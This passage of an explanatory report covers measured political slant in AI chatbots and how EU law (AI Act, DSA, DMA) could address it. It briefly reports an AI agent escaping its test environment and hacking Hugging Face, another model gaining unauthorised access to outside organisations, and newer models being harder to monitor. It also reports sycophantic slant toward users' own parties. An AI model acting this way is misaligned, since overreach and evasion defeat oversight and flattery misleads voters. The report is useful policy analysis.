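The readers update their opinions, write new posts, and the AI edits those too. After one step, the average opinion is 0.521. After two steps it is about 0.534, and after three about 0.543. Each step adds less than the one before, because people keep returning partly to their initial opinion. The total shift in the long run is the one-off bias times a multiplier:

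(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 1.89

0.03 × 1.89 ≈ 0.057

The average therefore settles at about 0.557. A network can also reduce the bias. If people are more stubborn, with λ at 0.6, the multiplier falls to about 0.63 and the long-run shift to 0.019, which is less than the one-off bias.

The formula relies on the strong assumptions that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI edits every post in the same way, and that each person exerts as much total influence as they receive. The other assumptions are that readers take the edited posts for the writers' real opinions, that there are no competing AI tools, news events or other media, and that the AI never changes.

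Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations. They used a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, varied how stubborn the users were, and applied the edits they had measured from Gemma 3 12B. When they tested how the population's characteristics affect the result, they had the AI edit the posts of 60% of users. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when people were not very stubborn and almost evenly divided, and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side.

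The figure of 8.9 is a ratio from the most favourable settings, so it doesn't mean that the AI changed most people's minds. The links between users were real, but their opinions and their influence on each other were simulated. Researchers have tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on human groups with some success, but Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that measuring amplification by an AI would require a large study on a real platform. Their model is more useful for showing what such a study should measure: the bias in each edit, how many people use the tool, and how readily their readers change their minds.

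LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026. Researchers could have studied how the tool affected discussions on the platform, but they would have needed users' original drafts.

### Tracing a slant to one instruction

A slant can also come from the instructions a platform gives the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this in "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to give readers background on posts. X had published the feature's instructions, so the researchers could reproduce the feature through xAI's programming interface.

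Researchers selected 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, and had Grok explain each one five times. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% when a post was pro-life. From these classifications, the researchers estimated a "support bias" of 0.24, meaning that Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (plausible range 9 to 38 points). Grok was also about 4 points more likely to contradict pro-choice posts.

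This gap might reflect differences between the posts, for example if the pro-life ones mentioned events that were easier to explain sympathetically. To find the cause, the researchers removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn and repeated the test on the same posts. One guideline asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it raised the support bias by 20 points, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

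The guideline does not mention abortion or any political position. A regulator who read it might suspect a slant but could not have predicted its direction or size on abortion. Measuring either required running the feature with and without the guideline. The result covers only one topic and posts from 2016, and it comes from a reconstruction of the feature, but it is the best evidence so far that one general sentence in a product's instructions can slant its output.

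### Audits of voting advice

Voting advice is easier to check than a summary because parties publish their positions. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tested the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, which is from the French company Mistral. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. It then compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch voting tools that match voters' answers to about 30 questions with parties' positions.

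According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Some parties, such as the Christian democratic CDA, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

Because every party had the same number of profiles, an accurate adviser should have named each about equally often. At least eleven parties were in parliament, so any two should have received at most about 18% of the recommendations. The excess over that share is too large to be explained by details of how the profiles were written or how the comparison tools weigh their questions.

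The chatbots favoured each side's largest party over the centre and smaller parties. A left-right scale could have missed this bias almost entirely, since recommendations for a party on the right and one on the left largely cancel out. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a system that predicts likely words may treat a party at the user's end of the spectrum as a "safe choice". But the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, so they did not simply pick the best-known party at each end.

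The civil liberties group Liberties ran a smaller test before Hungary's election in April 2026. According to Liberties' *Testing Political Advice in General-Purpose AI Systems* (2026), the five profiles came from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting tool, and each matched one party's positions exactly. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* reports that researchers gave each profile to both ChatGPT and Gemini ten times with a direct question about whom to vote for and ten times with a request for percentage matches, for a total of 200 answers.

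Both chatbots usually recognised the profile of the governing party, Fidesz, but often failed to recognise that of Tisza, the opposition party that went on to win a two-thirds majority. Marton (2026) reports in *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk* that ChatGPT identified Tisza in no more than one of ten attempts. The same prompt also produced different party lists and percentages across attempts, so asking each question only once might have produced a correct or bad match by chance.

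The chatbots often began by saying they could not tell anyone how to vote, then ranked the parties. An auditor who counted these openings as refusals would have missed the advice that followed. More recent chatbots may be more careful. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that in a November study chatbots mostly avoided naming a party, with Grok and ChatGPT the most likely to express a preference. When a chatbot doesn't name a preferred party, auditors have to look for slant in what it says about the parties, which is harder to score.

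### When the answer depends on who is asking

Most audits send questions to a model through a programming interface, without a user's history, but the products people use may adapt to earlier conversations. To include this effect, researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five American states in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results.

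A browser extension sent ChatGPT questions about candidates, policies and local election news through each participant's own account. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each of the four answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Neither was told which answers had used memory.

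Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. If two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, while an answer with memory and one without differ by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 can be an effect of memory. The researchers found roughly these differences. Memory also moved answers towards the participant's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, so the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

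An ordinary audit would miss this small sycophantic effect even with a very large sample. If memory moves the chatbot's answers to Democrats 0.1 points one way and its answers to Republicans 0.1 points the other, the average shift across equal numbers of both is zero. Testing invented profiles in a fresh account would also miss the effect, because the chatbot would have no earlier conversations to remember.

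Written instructions can have a similar effect. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to the instructions for their editing task, the bias moved in the expected direction. For example, the models' bias in favour of abortion weakened, and even reversed, as the viewpoint became more conservative. A bias measured with particular instructions and a particular user may therefore not appear when the same model is used with different ones.

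### Classifiers and judges with leans of their own

Most researchers can't afford to pay people to read thousands of answers, so they use software to score them. The classifiers in the editing study agreed with human labels on 87% of the Twitter posts, but on only 82% of those about feminism, a topic with some of the largest shifts. AI judges can make similar mistakes, and may have the same bias they are supposed to detect. If a judge has learned to treat one side's vocabulary as the normal way to describe an issue, it will rate text slanted toward that side as neutral.

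Companies often check the models they use as graders by comparing their judgments. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the models grade consistently, but they can still make the same mistakes. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies express largely similar opinions, possibly because they learned from much the same text.

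Comparing two scores from the same judge helps more. If a classifier rates every text 0.1 too high, the error disappears when researchers subtract the original post's score from the edited one's. The Princeton researchers benefited in the same way, because their judges rated answers with and without memory together. But subtraction doesn't remove an error that affects only one of the two texts. For example, a classifier built from human tweets might rate polished, confident prose as more supportive than it is. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the measured bias followed the viewpoint in the experiment with political viewpoints, but having people rate a sample of the edits would be a better check.

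### No agreed neutral point

Even a perfect judge would need to know what an unbiased answer looks like. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". A neutral summary of the wealth-tax debate could give both sides equal space, give more space to the side with better evidence, or reflect how many economists or voters hold each view. A model that followed one of these rules would look biased under the others.

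One way to measure bias is to ask readers whether they see it. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford University and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Agreement between opposing groups is useful evidence because neither can easily dismiss it as the other's prejudice. But readers may not notice a missing argument, and an accurate answer may seem slanted to people who have the facts wrong.

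The right baseline also depends on the task. In the editing study, turning a post that denies climate change into one that accepts it counts as bias, even though the new post is closer to the scientific evidence. This makes sense for an editing tool, since the user asked for better prose and would publish the result under their own name. If the same user asked a chatbot whether the climate was changing, an accurate answer would not be biased merely because it contradicted them.

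Editing and voting advice are the easiest uses to audit because an auditor can compare the output with the user's own text or the parties' published positions. For summaries, an auditor can still show that two models, or two versions of the same model, slant a debate differently, but has to choose and defend a standard before calling either biased.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

To audit the chatbot in Case A, outsiders would need the product that voters use, with its standing instructions, web search and memory, and a record of when the company changed any of them. They would also need permission to ask a great many questions. Suppose that 20% of the voter profiles in a test best match a certain party, but the chatbot recommends it for 25%. With 100 profiles, chance alone typically moves the share by about 4 percentage points:

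√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

An excess of 5 points would then mean little. With 1,000 profiles, the typical variation falls to about 1.3 points, so the same excess would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

To find the cause, the auditor would have to switch off parts of the product one at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with X's guidelines. They could do this because X had published the guidelines. If a chatbot's instructions are secret, only the company can run this test or let someone else run it. Studying memory also requires real accounts and their owners' consent. The Princeton participants could read every answer before sharing it and hide any personal details.

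If the company presents its own evaluation as evidence, the auditor needs the prompts, the answers and the grader's instructions to repeat the scoring with other judges. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions for anyone to reuse. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its grader's instructions, which are enough to understand the method but not to reproduce the scores.

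In Case B, an auditor could write posts for and against the flats, run them through the tool and measure whether it softens one side more than the other. To find out how often real users accept the softer version, and whether they change it back before posting, the auditor would also need users' original posts, the tool's suggestions and the published texts. The platform may not keep the first two.

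## Who enforces the rules, and what the Digital Services Act adds

Outside auditors can publish their findings, but only a public authority can force a company to hand over a chatbot's instructions or test results. Which authority is responsible depends mainly on who built the product and how many people use the service it is part of.

### Who supervises what

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU, through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI redrew the line between them in July 2026 and made the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems:

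- systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on a model from the same corporate group;
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.

The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems. It supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider, so an insurer that drafts letters with ChatGPT still answers to its national authority.

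The first group has exceptions, including medical devices, critical infrastructure and AI for the courts. Systems intended to influence elections are not an exception, although the Act lists them under the same point of Annex III as AI for the courts. The AI Office would therefore supervise a voting-advice chatbot if the same company made both the chatbot and its model.

| Case | Product | Who supervises the system |
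| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Chatbot on the company's own model | AI Office |
| B | "Improve my post" button on a licensed model | AI Office if the platform is "very large" under the DSA, otherwise a national authority |
| C | Lender's chatbot on a licensed model | National authority |
| D | Newspaper's voting-advice tool on a licensed model | National authority |

The chatbots in Case A and Case D could have different supervisors even if they use the same model and lean the same way. If a national authority suspects that the chatbot in Case A breaks the rules, it has to ask the AI Office to take up the matter. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, so its answer may come after the election, which is three weeks away in Case A.

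### The AI Office's powers

The Digital Omnibus did not change the AI Office's powers over models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office can:

- request documents and information from the provider;
- evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, if the provider's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk;
- require access to the model for that purpose, through a programming interface or by other means, including source code;
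- request that the provider comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary.

Under Article 101, a provider that breaches its duties, withholds information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Evaluation is the most useful of these powers against a hidden lean. Officials could run their own tests, with and without the model's standing instructions, instead of relying on the company's. But they could do so only if they suspected a breach of the provider's duties or a systemic risk, and it is disputed whether a political lean can be either.

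A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office does not have to act on an alert. Researchers outside the panel cannot issue one, but they can publish evidence that the panel might use.

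The Digital Omnibus set out the AI Office's powers over systems in more detail. Officials can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its data and question its staff. They can also order a company to explain its system or preserve data. A preservation order would be useful in Case B if the platform normally deletes users' original drafts. A company can decline a "simple request" for information, but anything it sends must be correct. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, the company has to answer.

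Before the AI Office finds that a system breaks the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of continuing the case. For systems, the AI Office can impose the same fines as national authorities, including up to 7% of turnover for prohibited manipulation. It must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and fines, which would include any finding about a slanted chatbot.

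### What an ordinary user can do

Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to believe that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the responsible market surveillance authority, without having to show that they were harmed. In Case A the complaint would go to the AI Office, which can use it as grounds to investigate. But the Act doesn't entitle the voter to a particular decision or to compensation.

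The voter also has little evidence to support a complaint, because they have seen only one conversation. A consumer group that had collected several hundred conversations would have a much better chance of succeeding, and an employee who had seen an instruction to favour a party would have an even better chance.

The AI Office has opened channels for such people. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, Andreas Mätzler writes that the office launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The platform in Case B could use the reporting channel if its supplier refused to explain the model's known limitations.

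### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the duties on models. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

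Security incidents have dominated enforcement since then. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

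In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach was caused mainly by an internal model it had never released. This objection would not help a company with a slanted chatbot, because the public is already using the chatbot.

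None of the publicly known questions concerns political bias or manipulation. The additional August questions may have touched on harmful manipulation, which signatories of the Code of Practice must assess, but neither Mätzler nor Borak mentions it. No fine or finding of non-compliance under the new powers had become public by early December.

A Commission spokesman made the office's position sound tougher in September, saying that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.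 They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers report, because the strictest duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

Staffing is part of the problem. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the number of people working on AI safety at 40, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. The Digital Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but subject to the normal EU budget procedure. With so few people, the office has good reason to put hacking ahead of slight bias in political answers, and it is unlikely to go looking for such bias.

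### The DSA's duty to assess risks

The DSA regulates the same products according to the size of their audience, regardless of the model behind them or the computation used to train it. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have extra duties once the Commission has designated them as "very large".

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, at least once a year. They must also do so before they launch any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on:

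- civic discourse and electoral processes;
- fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information, media pluralism and non-discrimination;
- public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The spread of illegal content is a separate item on the list, so the other effects can count even if everything on the service is lawful. They can also count if nobody intended them. A slanted summary therefore fits this wording much more easily than that of Article 5 of the AI Act.

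Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find. Their measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and can include changing a feature's design or testing and adapting an algorithm. Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit every year. They must also publish their risk assessments and audit reports, though they may remove confidential information.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Under paragraph 4, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or how well a company reduces them. Under paragraph 12, a wider group, including researchers at non-profit organisations, can use data publicly accessible on the service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the research group AlgorithmWatch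 is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

| | AI Act, Article 55 | DSA, duties for very large services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depends on | The model's capabilities | The number of users in the EU |
| Responsible company | Provider of the model | Provider of the platform or search engine |
| Effects on elections | Covered only if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities | Covered expressly |
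| Independent scrutiny | Evaluators under the voluntary Code of Practice | Yearly audit, vetted researchers |
| Public risk report | A summary, only where necessary | Yes, without confidential parts |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The Commission has applied these duties to the effects of an algorithm as well as to illegal content. In November 2026, it provisionally concluded that TikTok's recommendations broke the law by drawing users into harmful "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). In December 2024, it ordered TikTok to preserve data in connection with the Romanian elections, according to its list of designated services.

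Such cases are slow. The Commission opened one against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, 31 months later. Meta can still inspect the file and reply before any decision, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

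On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier. The additional duties start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will then have to assess the risks ChatGPT poses, including its effects on elections and fundamental rights.

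Statements from before 31 August 2026 that standalone chatbots are outside the DSA's top tier are out of date for ChatGPT. They are still correct for its competitors, since no other standalone chatbot was on the Commission's list in November. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, well above the threshold, but the Commission was still examining the figure. According to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the Commission said at the time that large AI models could fall under the DSA if another service integrated them.

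It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and the 159.1 million users on the Commission's list are users of ChatGPT's search function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says its powers extend to "any related system" where applicable. By early November it had not published the text of its decision.

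The Next Web argued in September that the designation does not cover the conversational part of ChatGPT. It quoted the law professor João Pedro Quintais, who considers ChatGPT partly a search engine, partly a platform and partly something like a publisher of its own content. Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which OpenAI would have to include in its assessment. They add that the assessment covers how a model selects, ranks and cites sources either way.

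The broader reading makes more sense in practice. The same product, and often the same model, produces answers with and without web search, and a voter who asks which party to choose may not notice whether ChatGPT looked anything up. If only answers that use web search counted, OpenAI could examine a summary of this week's tax debate and ignore nearly the same summary written without a search. Still, the Commission designated a search engine, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that a conversation without a search is a different service. Until the decision is public or a court rules on it, researchers can most safely rely on the DSA for answers that use web search.

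Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, OpenAI's new DSA duties will apply before the French presidential election in spring 2027. But outsiders will probably not be able to read OpenAI's first assessment before the vote, because companies have up to three months after receiving their first audit report to publish their assessments.

### The Grok investigation

The Commission's most advanced DSA case about a chatbot concerns Grok, which X built into its social network. Users had been able to make Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, which has been a designated platform since 2023.

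The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being, and whether it should have sent the Commission a risk report before launching Grok's features. Neither question concerns political slant, which Tsirtsis and colleagues later found in Grok-generated explanations of posts on X.

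On the same day, the Commission widened an older case about how X selects posts for its users. According to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*, the case now covers "all systemic risks" associated with X's recommender systems. Those risks include effects on civic discourse, so the case could address political bias in the posts X selects, but not in the text Grok writes.

The Grok investigation was still undecided in early December. Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance, considers it a test of whether the DSA works in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). She reports that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should make clear that platforms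 cannot leave such features out of their risk reports.

If a company can rate a risk of that kind as low, it could do the same with a slight political lean, whose harm is far easier to dispute. Vergnolle similarly asks what regulators can achieve with contested content if they fail with the most clearly illegal content. The US government is also pressing the Commission to enforce the DSA less strictly, and would presumably press harder over a case about an American chatbot's politics than over one about abuse images.

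### How the two laws fit together

A service such as ChatGPT is subject to both laws. Recital 118 of the AI Act deals with models that are part of very large platforms or search engines. If a company manages the risks of these models properly under the DSA, authorities should presume it has also met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The DSA expressly covers effects on elections and civic discourse, so it is likely to be the main law for political slant in these services.

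The Digital Omnibus follows the same approach. Its recital 32 calls the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI systems in very large services. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards, and the officials who enforce the DSA can ask the AI Office for its opinion.

This order avoids duplicate paperwork, but if a company leaves a chatbot's bias out of its DSA assessment, as X left out Grok, the AI Office may not notice, because it expects that assessment to cover the subject first. Officials also need the company's consent to use information from a case under one law in a case under the other. Test results that the AI Office obtained from a model's provider might therefore never reach the team that examines the same company's chatbot under the DSA.

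Under Recital 136 of the AI Act, the marking and labelling duties are particularly relevant to helping very large services meet their DSA obligations to find and reduce the risks of AI-generated content, including risks to elections. For example, a platform that can detect watermarks could check whether the longer AI-written posts about a referendum mostly favour one side.

### What the DSA changes in Case A and Case B

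The DSA would help in Case A if the Commission had designated the chatbot as a very large search engine. The company would then have to consider how recommending two parties too often could affect elections, even if it had never promoted voting advice. It could not avoid this duty by arguing, as it might under the AI Act, that the lean is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

The company could reduce the risk by retraining the model, linking to the parties' own programmes or having the chatbot decline to recommend a party. Vetted researchers could ask for data on how the chatbot answered voting questions during the campaign. Public data would help them less, because nearly all chatbot conversations are private.

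If the chatbot has 20 million users in the EU, none of this applies, even if half the voters in one small country rely on it. The same is true of a larger chatbot that does not qualify as a search engine or platform. A designated company could also accept that its chatbot leans but consider the effect on elections too small to need correction. The DSA does not define a balanced answer or limit how far a chatbot may lean, so the Commission would have to show that the company's assessment was inadequate.

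The DSA adds more in Case B, because it places duties on the platform as well as the model's supplier. A very large platform has to assess its own features, including the instructions it gives a licensed model. It is also the only company that can compare what users typed with what they posted.

LinkedIn is a real example of this situation. It has been a designated platform since April 2023, so it already had a duty to assess systemic risks from features such as its former tool for improving posts. Whether softened opinions counted as such a risk would have depended on how significantly they affected civic discourse.

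As under the AI Act, the quarrel about the flats is too small to be a systemic risk by itself. The platform would have to look for a wider pattern, such as a tool that softens criticism of building projects or governments across the EU. Vetted researchers could look for that pattern too, if the drafts still exist. If the platform deletes drafts as soon as users press "post", it can tell the researchers that it has no such data. The Commission can order a platform to preserve data for an investigation, but somebody first has to suspect that the tool is changing people's opinions.

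## Proposals to close the gap, and the objections to them

Neither the AI Act nor the DSA requires a chatbot's answers to be balanced. Scholars and campaigners have proposed remedies, from more competition between AI companies to a legal duty to tell the truth. Critics reply that some would achieve little and others would give officials too much influence over political speech.

### Competition and user influence

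Kuenzler and Schmid argue that both laws reduce communication bias only as a "byproduct" of rules on safety and illegal content. They also object that the AI Act's strongest tools, such as data checks, testing and documentation, apply mostly before release. After release, the Act relies largely on providers to monitor themselves, and users can complain but have no say in a product's design.

The criticism about timing is less accurate now that the AI Office can enforce the duties on model providers and the Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA. But neither change created a duty to address slant specifically, so the "byproduct" argument still holds.

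Kuenzler and Schmid want to change companies' incentives instead of regulating more content. Companies profit from attention, while slanted information harms users. Rules on content would force companies to act as editors and make it easier for governments to pressure them. If several equally accurate models were slanted in different directions, no single slant would dominate public debate.

Kuenzler and Schmid think that competition is not enough by itself and that users should also have a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate answers, throughout a model's life. They do not explain in detail how millions of users would do this. If this meant letting everyone adjust a chatbot to their own taste, many people would probably choose one that agreed with them, which would make sycophancy worse.

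### What the Digital Markets Act could do

Kuenzler and Schmid's main legal tool is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), Regulation (EU) 2022/1925. It restricts "gatekeepers", which are companies that control important digital services such as search engines, operating systems and social networks. Four of its rules could help smaller AI companies compete:

- Gatekeepers may not favour their own services over competitors' services.
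- They need users' consent to combine personal data from different services.
- They may not use business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers.
- They must give other companies access to certain data and functions.

Kuenzler and Schmid expect these rules to produce a wider choice of models and less bias from exclusive datasets. The second effect is less plausible, because skewed data are only one cause of slant.

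The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) listed 23 services of seven gatekeepers in April 2026, and none was a chatbot. The Commission decided not to revise the DMA, but its *DMA Review* page says it will assess whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", a category the law already covers. The law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* explains that this is difficult because the category was defined with products like Alexa and Siri in mind. A virtual assistant must give access to other services or control connected devices, so a chatbot that books taxis fits the definition better than one that only answers questions. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately. Kuenzler and Schmid would also add language models to the law as a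 separate category.

The DMA already affects chatbots indirectly. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open Android, which 60% of EU users have on their phones, to competing AI assistants. From July 2027, users will be able to start another company's assistant by voice and have it act in their apps, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). From January 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search.

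The best argument for acting now comes from the think tank Bruegel (2026), which points out that European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's dominance in search and largely failed. But the Android decision may be weaker than it looks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that competitors will need certification, run by Google, to use five of the features.

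### Do models from different companies lean differently?

More competitors would produce more varied answers only if their models differed politically. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models from different developers in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a city's decision to protect undocumented migrants. Three AI judges scored the answers from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

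The raw scores make the models look more uniform than they were, because the judges' real midpoint was not zero. They gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of 15.5. Measured from there, the seven models leaned left by 9 to 23 points and Grok leaned right by 23.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly outside American politics. On direct questions, all nine took the same side on 11 issues, although Alali and colleagues count only 8 in their summary. Some of the 11, such as equal rights for women, are hardly controversial in Europe, and four of the nine models came from OpenAI. The clearest disagreement was along national lines, with only DeepSeek's model defending China's treatment of minorities and its claims in the South China Sea.

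*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) made a larger comparison and found more variety. It had each of 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in six languages, then rate how favourable its own descriptions were. The results differed between Western, Russian, Chinese and Arabic models, and American models differed from each other on progressive values. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier when prompted in French and Spanish. A new competitor with different aims can therefore produce different answers.

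Companies may still converge if they train for similar qualities. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of safety training correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. *POW* (2025) found that newer models from most companies leaned further left by default, but would also express a wider range of views when prompted. Even the ranking of models is uncertain. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) cites research in which Llama 4 leaned about the same way as Grok, but Khetan and Khetan's Llama model was the furthest left.

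Competition is more promising against biases that serve one company. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some models play down their own developers' controversies. A user who asked a competitor's model about one of these controversies would probably get a franker answer. But switching would not help on issues where the popular models lean the same way, and the voter in Case A would not know to switch.

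### Mandatory tests with public results

A more direct remedy would require providers to test their models for political slant and publish the results. Kuenzler and Schmid want audits to check how closely models' answers match parties' positions, using datasets such as GermanPartiesQA, and whether the answers change to please the user.

The EU could require providers to perform and publish bias checks by building on Article 53, which already requires technical documentation. The Commission can update the annexes that list what this documentation must contain. But providers currently only have to describe any bias checks they do, and requiring them to perform and publish checks would probably need new legislation. A revised Code of Practice would be quicker, though only signatories would have to follow it.

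The best argument for this proposal is that companies would no longer benefit from failing to check for slant. Public results would also let newspapers, schools and voters compare products. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" with separate results for economic, social and other issues, and different labels for different countries.

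The strongest objection is that companies would improve their scores without improving their products. A developer could train its model to answer the published questions even-handedly and leave its ordinary summaries slanted. Changing the questions regularly would make this harder. The duty would also have to cover finished products, because their instructions can add a slant.

### Independent audits after release

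Kuenzler and Schmid also propose giving vetted outside researchers access to language models, as the DSA does for very large services. Authorities could investigate without waiting for a company's own report, act on users' complaints and order changes to a product's design.

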